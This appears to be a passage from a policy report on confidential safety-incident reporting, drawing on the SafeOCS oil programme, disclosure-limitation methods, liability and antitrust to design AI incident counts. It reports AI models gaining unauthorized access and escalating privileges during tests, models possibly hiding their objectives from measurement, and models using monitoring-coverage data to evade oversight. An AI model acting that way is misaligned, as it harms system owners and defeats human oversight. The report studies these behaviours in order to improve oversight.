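- The public can't obtain a report under the Freedom of Information Act.
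- The bureau can't disclose identifiable information for any non-statistical purpose unless the company consents.
- Bureau staff or contractors who release identifiable data commit a felony, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

The ban on other uses covers enforcement. *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data (ISD) Program* (Collia and Pittman, 2018), a presentation by the programme's managers at the two agencies, adds that BSEE doesn't get advance copies of the published results.

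BSEE still has to know whether companies are filing their mandatory reports, so each time one arrives, SafeOCS sends BSEE an automatic email with only the date, the company's name and ID, and a reference number. The emails don't reveal what failed or why, but BSEE could count them to learn how many failures each company reported. In an AI programme based on counts, companies would want to keep that number confidential, so the collector should tell a regulator only that a developer has filed its quarterly return.

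The voluntary programme began with a pilot in which six operators, two drilling companies and a service company supplied data for 2014 to 2017. Each signed an agreement on what it would submit and what rights it kept. The bureau converted the data to a common format and merged duplicate reports of the same event. Company experts then reviewed the combined data in secure rooms, where they could see their own company's records but not those of other companies. A disclosure review board checked whether readers of the draft report could identify a company, and the bureau's confidentiality officer had the final say. The company experts also sat on the review board during the pilot, but the bureau planned to end this overlap.

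An agency that holds every company's records can also study differences between companies, which industry totals alone cannot show, without naming any company. The bureau found that operators who pulled blowout preventers up for repair more often when the equipment was out of use tended to pull them up less often during operations, when a failure is more dangerous.

### How many companies take part

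In July 2018, BSEE's director, Scott Angelle, said that participation in SafeOCS had risen from 3 percent to 59 percent, but BSEE (2018) does not explain what the percentages measure. The statement accompanied a report on well control equipment in 2017, and none of the participation figures in that report is 59 percent. According to the summary of the report in SafeOCS's *Latest Updates* (2026), 18 of 25 operators (72 percent) submitted failure reports, which involved 45 of 59 rigs (76 percent), and those 18 operators had drilled 90.2 percent of new wells. The failure reports were also compulsory, so even a clear rise in participation would be poor evidence that confidentiality attracts companies.

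The voluntary programme is a better test. By May 2022, it had grown from nine companies to 22 that had committed to share their incident databases, including 16 operators that produced about 92 percent of the Gulf of Mexico's oil and gas in 2020. According to SafeOCS, the law and the individual agreements satisfied the pilot companies' legal and confidentiality concerns. This is fairly good evidence that strong protection makes sharing acceptable, although a commitment to share does not guarantee complete data.

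The National Academies found that the voluntary programme still had no measure of activity, so it could not calculate rates. The programme's public dashboard also didn't sort process safety events by tier, which would have been useful because the programme accepts the Tier 3 and 4 events that IOGP doesn't pool. Confidentiality probably wasn't what prevented the programme from calculating rates, since BSEE already receives hours worked from almost every offshore company and the bureau could ask participants for the same figures.

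Confidentiality also doesn't guarantee complete reporting, as the missing valve failures show. Reports of well control equipment failures fell from 995 in 2019 to 633 in 2020 and 389 in 2021. The 2021 drop was 39 percent, while the number of wells started fell by only 9.5 percent. Equipment may have become more reliable, or companies may have reported a smaller share of failures.

### When the regulator wants its own copy

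In September 2022, BSEE proposed to end the option of reporting well control failures to SafeOCS, because it would get the reports sooner if companies sent them directly to BSEE. API (2022) and other trade associations objected to the proposed changes, as did a retired engineer whose letter appears in Bud's Offshore Energy's *Well Control Rule comments* (2022). BSEE had a reasonable case, since a regulator can't do anything about a rig's faulty blowout preventer if it learns of the fault only through an annual total.

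The final rule, issued in August 2023, was a compromise. It required companies to send failure data to both BSEE and its designated third party. CIPSEA still covered the statistics bureau's copy, but it doesn't cover reports sent directly to BSEE, which the public might obtain under the Freedom of Information Act. The compromise therefore removed much of the practical value of CIPSEA's confidentiality protection, although the law itself didn't change.

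In February 2026 the regulator proposed to reverse this. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) would drop the second copy whenever a third party collects the reports. The whole proposal, which also relaxes two other requirements, is estimated to save the industry only about $43,000 a year. Its effect on who can read the reports would be more important. The comment period ran until March 25, according to Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* (2026).

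SafeOCS was still active in 2026. In January it released a special report on underground safety valves. In April the statistics bureau sought to renew the mandatory collection, keeping the short compliance emails, according to PolicyRisk's *Offshore Oil Barriers Get Reporting Renewal* (2026). But the programme's sponsor has changed. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that the Interior Department combined its two offshore bureaus in July, which critics said undid reforms made after Deepwater Horizon. By August the department was proposing offshore drilling rules through a new Marine Minerals Administration, as Oil & Gas Online's *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule* shows. The merger doesn't weaken CIPSEA's protection of reports already at the statistics bureau, but that law can't require a new sponsor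 to keep funding the programme.

An AI programme could face the same problem with duplicate reports. A developer might send its counts to a statistical agency under strict secrecy and describe the same events to California, the EU and a court, but the agency's promise would cover only the copy it received. A statistical agency is still worth considering as the collector, because Congress might not need to write a new confidentiality law. CIPSEA can cover industries other than oil, and BTS's *Precursor Safety Data Publications* include a pilot report from a similar programme for shipping. The agency would need money and people who understand AI models.

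### What six companies can learn from one total

Published results can reveal information about individual companies even if the collector keeps their figures confidential. Suppose six developers have 12, 5, 1, 1, 1 and 0 events, and the collector publishes only the total, 20. Each developer can subtract its own count to get the combined count of the other five.

| Developer's own count | Events at the other five | What it knows about every rival |
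|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | None has more than 8 |
| 5 | 15 | None has more than 15 |
| 1 | 19 | None has more than 19 |
| 0 | 20 | None has more than 20 |

The developer with 5 events gets the closest upper limit on the largest count, which is 12. Its limit is 15. The developer with 12 events learns that it had more than all its rivals combined. The developer with 5 can calculate the largest count exactly if the three developers with one event each have already announced them and it believes that the remaining developer had none.

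Statistical agencies have dealt with the problem of keeping company figures confidential for decades, mostly when publishing totals such as sales by industry. They commonly use three tests to decide whether to withhold a total.

1. A minimum number of contributors, often three. With only two, each could subtract its own figure and know the other's exactly.
2. A dominance rule. The agency withholds a total if the largest one or two contributors make up more than a set share of it. Here the largest has 60 percent and the largest two have 85 percent.
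3. The *p*-percent rule. The agency withholds a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest one's figure to within *p* percent.

The third test is the most closely tied to what a rival can do. The agency withholds the total if

total − largest − second largest < (*p* ÷ 100) × largest

In the example, the left side is 20 − 12 − 5, or 3, which is 25 percent of 12. An agency using a *p* of 20 would publish the total, and one using 30 would withhold it. Agencies often keep *p* secret because someone who knew it could narrow down a withheld figure.

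#### Leaks between tables

Withholding one number is often not enough. Suppose the 20 events are 9 in testing, 7 in internal use and 4 in customer use, and the collector withholds the 7. Readers can recover it by subtracting 9 and 4 from 20. The collector has to withhold a second number, even if publishing it would have been harmless by itself.

Comparisons over time can also reveal one company's figures. Suppose a seventh developer joins, and the collector publishes the next year's total for all seven (26) and, to show the trend, for the original six (22). Readers can subtract to find that the newcomer had 4 events. To prevent this, the collector would have to wait until several companies had joined before publishing both totals, or get the newcomer's consent. A corrected total can also expose a company. If last year's total changes from 20 to 24 soon after one developer announces that it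 has found some old incidents, readers will guess that the extra 4 were that developer's.

### Remedies and what they cost

#### Longer periods, broad bands and delay

Publishing a three-year total makes it harder to connect a number with a particular incident, but does little to hide the count of a dominant contributor. If each developer's count stayed the same every year, the three-year total might be 60, with 36 from the largest developer and 15 from the second largest. The second largest could subtract its own 15 and get an upper limit of 45 for the largest, which is 25 percent too high, the same margin as with a one-year total. A three-year total also has a large drawback for AI, because it would mix several generations of models.

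Publishing a band for the total, such as "11 to 25 events", hides more than publishing the exact number. A developer with 5 events would know only that the others had between 6 and 20. But the total could double from 12 to 24 without leaving the band, while a rise from 25 to 26 would move it into the next one.

Companies might be more willing to publish figures under their own names after a two-year delay, because an old figure is less embarrassing once the developer has retired the model behind it. The figures would still become public eventually, and the delay would make them nearly useless as a warning. A delayed table with company names should therefore supplement a combined total published promptly.

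#### Random noise

The collector could add a random number to the total before publishing it. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for how much noise is enough. It limits how much any one company's figure can affect the chance of any published result. In symbols, for two sets of figures *D* and *D′* that differ only in one company's count,

probability of a result given *D* ≤ *e*^ε × probability of the same result given *D′*

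A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. At ε = 1, changing one company's count can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. The standard method adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale is *M* ÷ ε, where *M* is the most that one company's data could change the total.

The cost depends on what the noise has to hide. The figures below use ε = 1.

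| What the noise hides | *M* | Half the time, the error exceeds | One time in ten, the error exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a company had one particular event | 1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| A company's whole count, up to 12 | 12 | 8 | 28 |

Adding enough noise to hide a single event changes a total of 20 only slightly, but a rival could still estimate the largest count almost as accurately as before. Hiding a company's whole count takes so much noise that the total is no longer useful. With the limit *M* set at 12, the published figure would be below 12 or above 28 half the time, and negative about 9 percent of the time. The collector would also have to choose *M* before seeing the counts, so it would probably need a higher limit. With a limit of 25, the error would exceed 17 half the time.

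Adding noise works better in larger industries. If 100 companies had 500 events in all and none had more than 12, the same noise would usually change the total by less than 2 percent. The noise doesn't grow with the number of companies, because it has to hide one company's count whether there are five others or 99.

#### Adding numbers that nobody can read

Cryptographic methods let companies calculate a total without showing their counts to anyone, including the collector. In a simple version, called secret sharing, each company splits its count into random pieces and sends one piece to each of several independent organizations. In the example, three companies have 12, 5 and 1 events, and only the last two digits of any sum matter.

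| | To organization 1 | To organization 2 | To organization 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with 12 events | 47 | 81 | 84 |
| Company with 5 events | 63 | 20 | 22 |
| Company with 1 event | 90 | 35 | 76 |
| Last two digits of the column's sum | 00 | 36 | 82 |

The first company's pieces add up to 212, which ends in 12. Each organization sees only random-looking numbers and publishes the result for its column. The results add up to 118, which ends in 18, the correct total. The companies' counts stay secret unless all three organizations combine their pieces.

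Secret sharing would suit developers that distrust the collector, but it doesn't solve the subtraction problem, because the published total is the same. It also prevents the collector from checking individual companies' counts. SafeOCS could spot the companies that reported no valve failures only because it could see who had reported. With secret sharing, an auditor would have to check each company's count before the company split it up.

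#### Accepting some disclosure

None of these methods can hide the largest developer's count completely and still give the public a useful total for six companies. Statistical agencies sometimes ask a dominant company for permission to publish, and CIPSEA allows disclosure with consent. But if the collector has to ask every year, the largest company can refuse when its figures are bad. The developers should probably agree at the outset that the collector will always publish the total, even if rivals can draw conclusions from it.

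It makes sense to protect descriptions of events more strictly than counts, because a rival that knows a developer had no more than 15 events has learned little about how its systems work. Keeping the most serious events secret would often be pointless, because developers already announce many of them or outsiders notice them. Publishing those events by name, as Britain does for gas releases, would reduce the companies' privacy only slightly.

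### AI figures that may have to stay secret

Some people have suggested adding cyber and security risks to Norway's RNNP. Vinnem opposes this and would deal with security risks separately, because people can't discuss threats and defences as openly as ordinary hazards. A public report on a weak password system, unlike one on corroded pipes, helps an attacker exploit the weakness.

His argument is convincing for descriptions of weaknesses but weaker for counts. It is also harder to apply to AI, because many of the important events are both safety failures and security breaches. When a model uses a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, the developer has lost control of the model and the server's owner has suffered an intrusion. Excluding security-related events would remove most of the serious cases from an indicator of unauthorized actions. The programme could count such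 an event at once and keep the flaw secret until it is fixed.

Figures on monitoring coverage need more care. An attacker would learn very little from an industry average of 60 percent, but a table showing that one developer doesn't monitor a certain internal tool at night would help anyone planning to steal from that developer. Models may also read the table online or in later training data, and a model inclined to evade monitoring could use it. The collector should therefore receive the detailed figures but publish only the average.

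Computing use is commercially sensitive. Rivals could use a developer's internal agent hours, for example, to tell how far it had automated its own research. Publishing only the developer's event count and rate wouldn't hide those hours, because 7 events at a rate of 2 per million hours means 3.5 million hours.

The collector could publish industry-wide hours as an index, with the first year set at 100, as Norway does for its combined risk indicator. If events rose from 20 to 30 while the index rose from 100 to 300, readers could see that the rate had halved without learning how many hours any developer's agents had run. But if one developer had most of the hours, the index would largely reveal that company's growth. The *p*-percent rule applies to hours as well as events, and hours may be harder to publish.

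Unfixed weaknesses are the clearest case for complete secrecy, even from most of the programme's participants. Delaying publication works better for weaknesses than for counts, because a flaw is much less useful to an attacker once the developer has repaired it. Some weaknesses, such as a type of jailbreak that works on every company's models, have no quick repair. The Frontier Model Forum's restricted sharing among members suits these better than a public table, and the public count can still include the incidents they cause.

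## How liability and competition change what companies report

A collector can promise to keep a developer's submission confidential, but the developer still has the logs, emails and meeting notes it used to compile the figures. Lawyers, regulators and investors may want to see those records. Managers will have these readers in mind when they decide how hard to look for safety events and how to classify the ones they find.

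### Where a reported figure can end up

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Suppose an AI agent deletes a small company's customer records and the owner sues the developer for negligence. The case will depend partly on whether the developer should have foreseen the danger. A quarterly report listing seven similar events would be strong evidence that it should have. A developer that had never counted such events could more easily argue that nobody expected this one.

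Companies often have their lawyers commission an investigation so that they can keep its findings out of lawsuits. The American bank Capital One did this after a hacker took data on about 100 million people in the United States in 2019. A court still ordered the bank to give the investigators' report to the customers who were suing it. The judge reasoned that the bank would have wanted a similar report anyway, and it had already shared this one with about 50 employees and four regulators. It would be even harder for an AI developer to argue that a quarterly safety return is legal advice.

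Some lawyers respond to the risk of liability by putting less in writing. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with computer breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing full reports, which makes it harder for a company to fix what went wrong. AI developers might also avoid writing full reports on borderline events, and the collector would never learn that anyone had discussed them.

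Regulators can use a company's reported figure as evidence of the events it covers or as evidence that the company lied about them. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a false report about serious events could itself violate the law. Honest mistakes carry less legal risk because the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

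A figure can also contradict what a company tells its investors. During the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, BP said in securities filings that up to 5,000 barrels a day were leaking, although it had much higher internal estimates. Government scientists later put the initial flow at about 62,000 barrels a day. In 2012 BP agreed to pay $525 million to settle charges that it had misled investors.

Warning investors that something could happen can mislead them if it already has. In 2018 Google found that a software flaw had exposed users' private data, but its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its previously disclosed risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer that warns investors its models "could" break into other people's systems therefore has a strong reason to disclose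 any break-ins that have already occurred.

### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic disclosed in its October 26, 2026 prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

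These appear to be the incidents that Anthropic described in September, but Anthropic counted four incidents, while Mills counts four models. The totals match here, although one model could easily cause several incidents.

The warnings about the future are broader. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that misaligned behavior by models in internal use could undermine its safety research, and that its ability to measure how aligned its models are may decline as they get better at hiding their objectives. This last warning matters for collecting safety indicators because a company that warns that its measurements may get worse is unlikely to guarantee that a falling count means safer models.

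Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that few of those words cover the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, though he considers the risk from current models low.

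Both criticisms are fair, but they are mostly about what a prospectus is for. Investors can sue over a false statement or misleading omission in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Companies therefore have good reason to list every hazard they can think of, but little reason to say how likely each one is. Anthropic's risk section is more than four times as long as Meta's was, by Mills's count, but nobody could use it to tell whether Anthropic became safer over the year.

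Openness about safety can also hurt a company politically. Anthropic warned investors that its position on AI safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). A public count of unauthorized actions would give its opponents a figure to use against it.

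### How other industries protect reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, DC, and all 92 people on board died. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

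The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year, but pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to collect the reports. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA can't use a report to punish the person who filed it unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days will usually avoid a penalty, as long as the mistake was not deliberate.

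Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a registered patient safety organization. The analysis then becomes privileged, so a patient who sues generally can't obtain it or use it as evidence. This privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical records.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious server. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, these protections cover liability, public disclosure, privilege and use by regulators. The act also contains an antitrust exemption, which the other two programmes lack.

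This act is the least dependable of the three. It expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress revived it with a short extension. It lapsed again on January 30, 2026, and returned on February 3 (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). The latest extension lasts only until December 11, 2026 (Alger, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) points out that companies can't make long-term plans around a law like this. Such lapses would do more damage to a long series of safety figures than to urgent warnings.

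| | What the law protects | What stays available |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation reports to NASA | The person who reports, from FAA penalties | Anything the FAA learns from other sources; reports of accidents and crimes |
| Patient safety law | A hospital's analysis of errors | Medical records; reports that other laws require |
| 2015 cybersecurity law | Companies that share signs of attacks and ways to stop them | Evidence that a company has from other sources |

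None of these laws was written to cover counts of AI events. A developer could share the address of a server that one of its agents had attacked, but a yearly total of unauthorized actions by its own models doesn't look much like a sign of an attack. The aviation programme is the most useful model for employees, because an engineer who reports that a colleague switched off a monitor needs individual protection.

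#### Whether protection raised reporting

In 2001, Denmark passed a law that promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported their mistakes. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before.

That increase is far too large to be chance. But the law that introduced the protection also made reporting compulsory and made it an offence to conceal an incident, and Naviair campaigned to persuade its staff to take part. The Danish figures are good evidence that the combination works, but they don't show how much protection would achieve alone.

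NASA's programme has also grown, from a few hundred reports a month in its early years to many thousands, partly because of electronic forms and airline programmes that forward their pilots' reports. NASA warns that these reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of pilots file one. So although the programme is the best-known example of protected reporting and has taught airlines a great deal, it hasn't produced any rates that can be used for benchmarking.

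Results in medicine are less encouraging. The Health Department's inspector general found in 2012 that staff had entered only about 14 percent of harmful events among hospital patients into their hospitals' own reporting systems. Staff had not recognized most of the others as reportable. The events dated from 2008, before hospitals could make much use of the 2005 law, but a legal privilege would not have fixed this problem, because fear of a lawsuit was not why staff left those events out. By 2019 about 59 percent of hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and nearly all of those found it valuable, but these figures don't measure the share of errors they reported.

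In cybersecurity, legal protection has not even maintained the volume of information sharing. The number of threat indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93 percent from 2020 to 2022, while the law's protections were in force. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general, who reported the drop, attributed it partly to one federal agency that stopped contributing.

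Legal protection for reports seems to help most when people know about an event and fear punishment for reporting it. AI developers have some events like that, but protection would do little about the many events their monitors missed.

#### The objection on behalf of injured people

A privilege can also keep evidence from people with a good claim. Marie Charles suffered severe brain damage in a Jacksonville, Florida hospital, and her family asked for the hospital's reports on her case and on similar errors. The hospital withheld some of them under the 2005 law. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled for the family, because state law required the hospital to make those reports and the state constitution gave patients a right to see them. AI developers would have the same difficulty withholding any report that SB 53 requires.

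Defenders of privileges usually reply that the underlying facts stay available. A patient can still get the medical record, question the doctors and hire an expert. Similarly, American courts can't admit the Chemical Safety Board's conclusions about a chemical accident in a suit for damages, but injured workers can prove the same facts with other evidence.

The reply is fairly good for hospitals and much weaker for AI. A patient knows which hospital treated them, but the owner of a damaged website may not know that an AI model was responsible, and only the developer can search the logs that contain the proof. A single transcript also doesn't show that the same thing happened seven times before, which is often what a plaintiff most needs to prove.

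A reasonable compromise would protect the return and the discussion of how to classify each event, but not the logs. The developer should have to keep the logs for several years, tell anyone whose systems its models entered, and give injured people the transcripts about their own case and about any similar earlier events. Companies would get less protection than they want, and some might stop sharing their analyses. But the public would probably not accept a safety programme that made harmful events harder to prove.

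### When comparing figures becomes an antitrust problem

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, American courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that loses a private lawsuit can owe three times the damage it caused.

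Companies can harm competition by exchanging figures, even if they never agree on a price. If every chicken processor knows what its rivals charge and how many birds they plan to raise, each can keep prices high without risking much business. The Justice Department accused Agri Stats, a company that compiles detailed reports for meat processors, of helping them do this. The risk is greatest when the figures are recent, identify companies, and concern prices, output or future plans.

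The three invented AI indicators differ a lot on this scale. Rivals could learn almost nothing about prices from a yearly count of unauthorized actions. Exchanging each company's agent hours would be riskier, because they are close to a measure of output. The share of safety tests completed before a release could be the riskiest if developers reported it during testing, because rivals could use it to estimate when a new model would arrive. Reporting it three months after the release would remove most of that danger.

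Sharing safety figures can also weaken the pressure to improve. Each company has a reason to become safer because customers may prefer the safer developer, but it can relax once it knows that its rivals are no better. Publishing the figures reduces this danger because customers then know as much as the companies do. Sharing them only among the six companies is the worst arrangement in this respect, although companies would accept it most readily.

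#### The old safety zone and six AI developers

From the 1990s until 2023, companies in many industries designed their surveys around a test that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had written for health care. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the agencies would not challenge an exchange of price and cost data if:

- an independent party, which could be a trade association, managed the survey;
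- the data were more than three months old;
- at least five companies contributed to each published statistic;
- no company accounted for more than 25 percent of any statistic;
- nobody could identify an individual company's figures from the results.

The table applies this test to the example of six developers with 12, 5, 1, 1, 1 and 0 events.

| Condition | Six AI developers | Result |
|---|---|---|
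| Independent manager | The Frontier Model Forum or a statistical agency | Probably passes |
| More than three months old | The collector waits three months after each quarter | Passes |
| At least five contributors | Six for the total, perhaps fewer for a breakdown by type of use | Passes for the total |
| No company above 25 percent | The largest has 12 of the 20 events, or 60 percent | Fails |
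| No identifiable figures | Rivals can subtract their own counts | Doubtful |

The 25 percent limit would be hard to meet even if the companies had similar safety records. If the largest developer has *x* times as many events as the average of the other five, its share of the total is

share = *x* ÷ (*x* + 5)

This exceeds 25 percent when *x* is above 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.67. Agent hours follow the same formula. One of six developers could easily run twice as many agents as the average of the others.

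Publishing an average of the six companies' rates might avoid the problem, because each company would contribute one-sixth of the statistic, or about 17 percent, whatever its size. But the agencies might not have accepted that reading, and the average would be misleading. If five developers each had 2 events in a million hours and a sixth had 1 event in 50,000 hours, the average of their rates would be 5 per million hours, while the pooled rate would be 2.2 per million.

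Companies whose exchange failed the test lost the promise and had to rely on the rule of reason, but failing did not itself make the exchange illegal. A court would probably accept a well-designed programme for exchanging figures about safety failures, which are much less sensitive than prices.

#### What replaced it

The Justice Department withdrew the health care statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. American Action Forum, a think tank, argues that Agri Stats probably operated outside the old safety zone, and that withdrawing the guidance left law-abiding companies with nothing to follow. If Agri Stats did operate outside the safety zone, the case for withdrawal is somewhat weaker, because enforcers could already pursue the kind of exchange that worried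 them.

The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and later extended the comment deadline to May 21, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether companies needed clearer guidance.

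The European Commission's guidelines, revised in 2023, have no equivalent of the five-company and 25 percent limits. The Commission considers what kind of data the companies exchange, how old and how detailed the data are, and how many companies are in the market. It is strictest about exchanges on future prices or output and more lenient about combined data, although combined data may still reveal what each company did when there are only a few. A European lawyer could therefore approve an annual total of AI events, but would have to weigh these factors to do so.

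#### Did antitrust doubts limit sharing about model copying?

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by training other models on their outputs. Citing Bloomberg, the International Center for Law & Economics said in a comment to the US agencies that the companies remained unsure what they could lawfully share.

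Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a bill to help AI developers work together against adversarial threats. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Schiff's office argues that legal uncertainty discourages this collaboration, and that the protection for sharing information about cyber threats has no equivalent in AI. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports the bill.

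Antitrust doubts plausibly limited sharing, but the evidence is thin. It comes mostly from the companies and from people who want to change the law, and their accounts don't show how much information stayed private. The companies also shared some information despite their doubts. Felstead suggests that antitrust fears may explain why the joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered only models that were already public, but companies have other good reasons to keep an unreleased model away from a rival.

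The bill might not protect a benchmarking programme. It would give developers an affirmative defence, so a company could still be sued and would have to prove that the defence applied. The defence covers only good-faith work to address specific AI security risks. The bill would probably need broader wording to cover a yearly count of false forms and bypassed fees.

#### The argument over a slowdown

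According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, developers have also approached Congress and regulators about something much larger, a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down development together. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both safety regulation and an exemption, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

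An agreement to slow down limits output, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Counting past safety failures doesn't limit output, but it could still become connected to such an agreement. Lawfare quotes an Anthropic essay in which the company expects that it would slow or pause development if its competitors verifiably did the same. A table of each developer's agent hours would help verify a slowdown, but it would also help a cartel check that its members were complying, and an enforcer might not be able to distinguish the two uses.

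In a lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026, private plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of an illegal pact to slow development, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit will probably make company lawyers more cautious about any meeting between these companies. A benchmarking programme should therefore have its own staff and agenda, and participants should never discuss release dates at its meetings.

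Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, so developers don't need to wait for Congress. One option is a business review, in which the Justice Department states whether it would currently challenge a particular plan. This suits benchmarking because the plan is easy to describe. The companies can submit the definitions, the reporting form, the publication delay and a sample of the published table. The answer would not bind private plaintiffs, but it would give the companies more guidance than further debate would.

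### What rankings and bonuses do to the figures

Competition is probably a bigger reason than antitrust law for a developer to report too little, because a ranking by reported events favors the company that finds the fewest. In the earlier example, Developer D looked safer than Developer C only because its monitors missed most of its events. A customer who relied on that comparison would choose D, the more dangerous of the two, and C would have less reason to keep paying for good monitoring.

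Companies outside the programme gain even more. If six developers publish their events and a seventh doesn't, the seventh can truthfully tell customers that it doesn't appear in any table of AI incidents, and its salespeople could quote its rivals' figures.

Bonuses have a similar effect inside a company. Shaw Group, a contractor at three nuclear plants owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, could earn bonuses for a low injury rate. Between 2004 and 2006, its safety manager, Walter Cardin, concealed or misclassified more than 80 injuries, including broken bones and torn ligaments. Shaw collected over $2.5 million in bonuses. A court sentenced Cardin to six and a half years in prison, and Shaw paid $6.2 million to settle with the government.

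A study of construction gives better evidence than a single fraud of how common underreporting is. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors with medical claims for the same workers. The contractors recorded 3.11 injuries per 100 workers in their logs and left out another 10.90 that qualified. Contractors whose workers rated the attitude to safety as poor left out 81 percent of qualifying injuries, compared with 47 percent at the others. A customer who ranked these contractors by their official rates would have learned very little about which were safer.

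The study did not test bonuses directly. In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office found very little research on that question. Two studies had analysed whether incentive programmes affected workers' reporting, and neither found a relationship. Several experts nevertheless told the office that bonuses tied to injury rates could discourage workers from reporting injuries. They are probably right about large bonuses for small teams, where one injury can cost everyone money, but nobody has measured the effect well.

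An AI developer could reclassify events more easily than a construction company can. A broken arm is hard to describe as something else, but a manager could honestly be unsure whether a model "bypassed" a restriction or just found a page that wasn't restricted. If an executive's bonus depended on keeping the number of Tier 2 events low, managers would tend to leave unclear events out of the count.

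A better bonus would reward a measure that managers can't improve by ignoring problems, such as the share of known faults that they fix on time. At Texas City, that share fell after BP dropped a similar measure from its bonus formula. An auditor would still need to check the repairs, because a manager can record a repair as finished when it isn't.

### Pressure to report more

Customers can give companies a reason to report. Oil companies commonly ask contractors for their injury rates before hiring them, so a contractor that refuses to report gets no work from them. Governments and large banks could likewise ask AI developers for a safety report before buying from them. They would do better to require a complete, audited report than to demand a low incident rate, because contractors who lose work over a high injury rate learn to underreport injuries.

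Insurers have an even stronger interest in accurate figures because they pay when something goes wrong. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects and grades each nuclear plant, and the utilities' insurer considers these grades when it sets premiums. A plant therefore can't lower its premium just by reporting good figures, because inspectors visit and judge the plant themselves.

Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers may therefore exclude the largest risks, which would remove their reason to ask developers about precursors to such incidents. They could still cover smaller losses, such as damage to a customer's data, and a developer might agree to a log audit in return for a lower premium.

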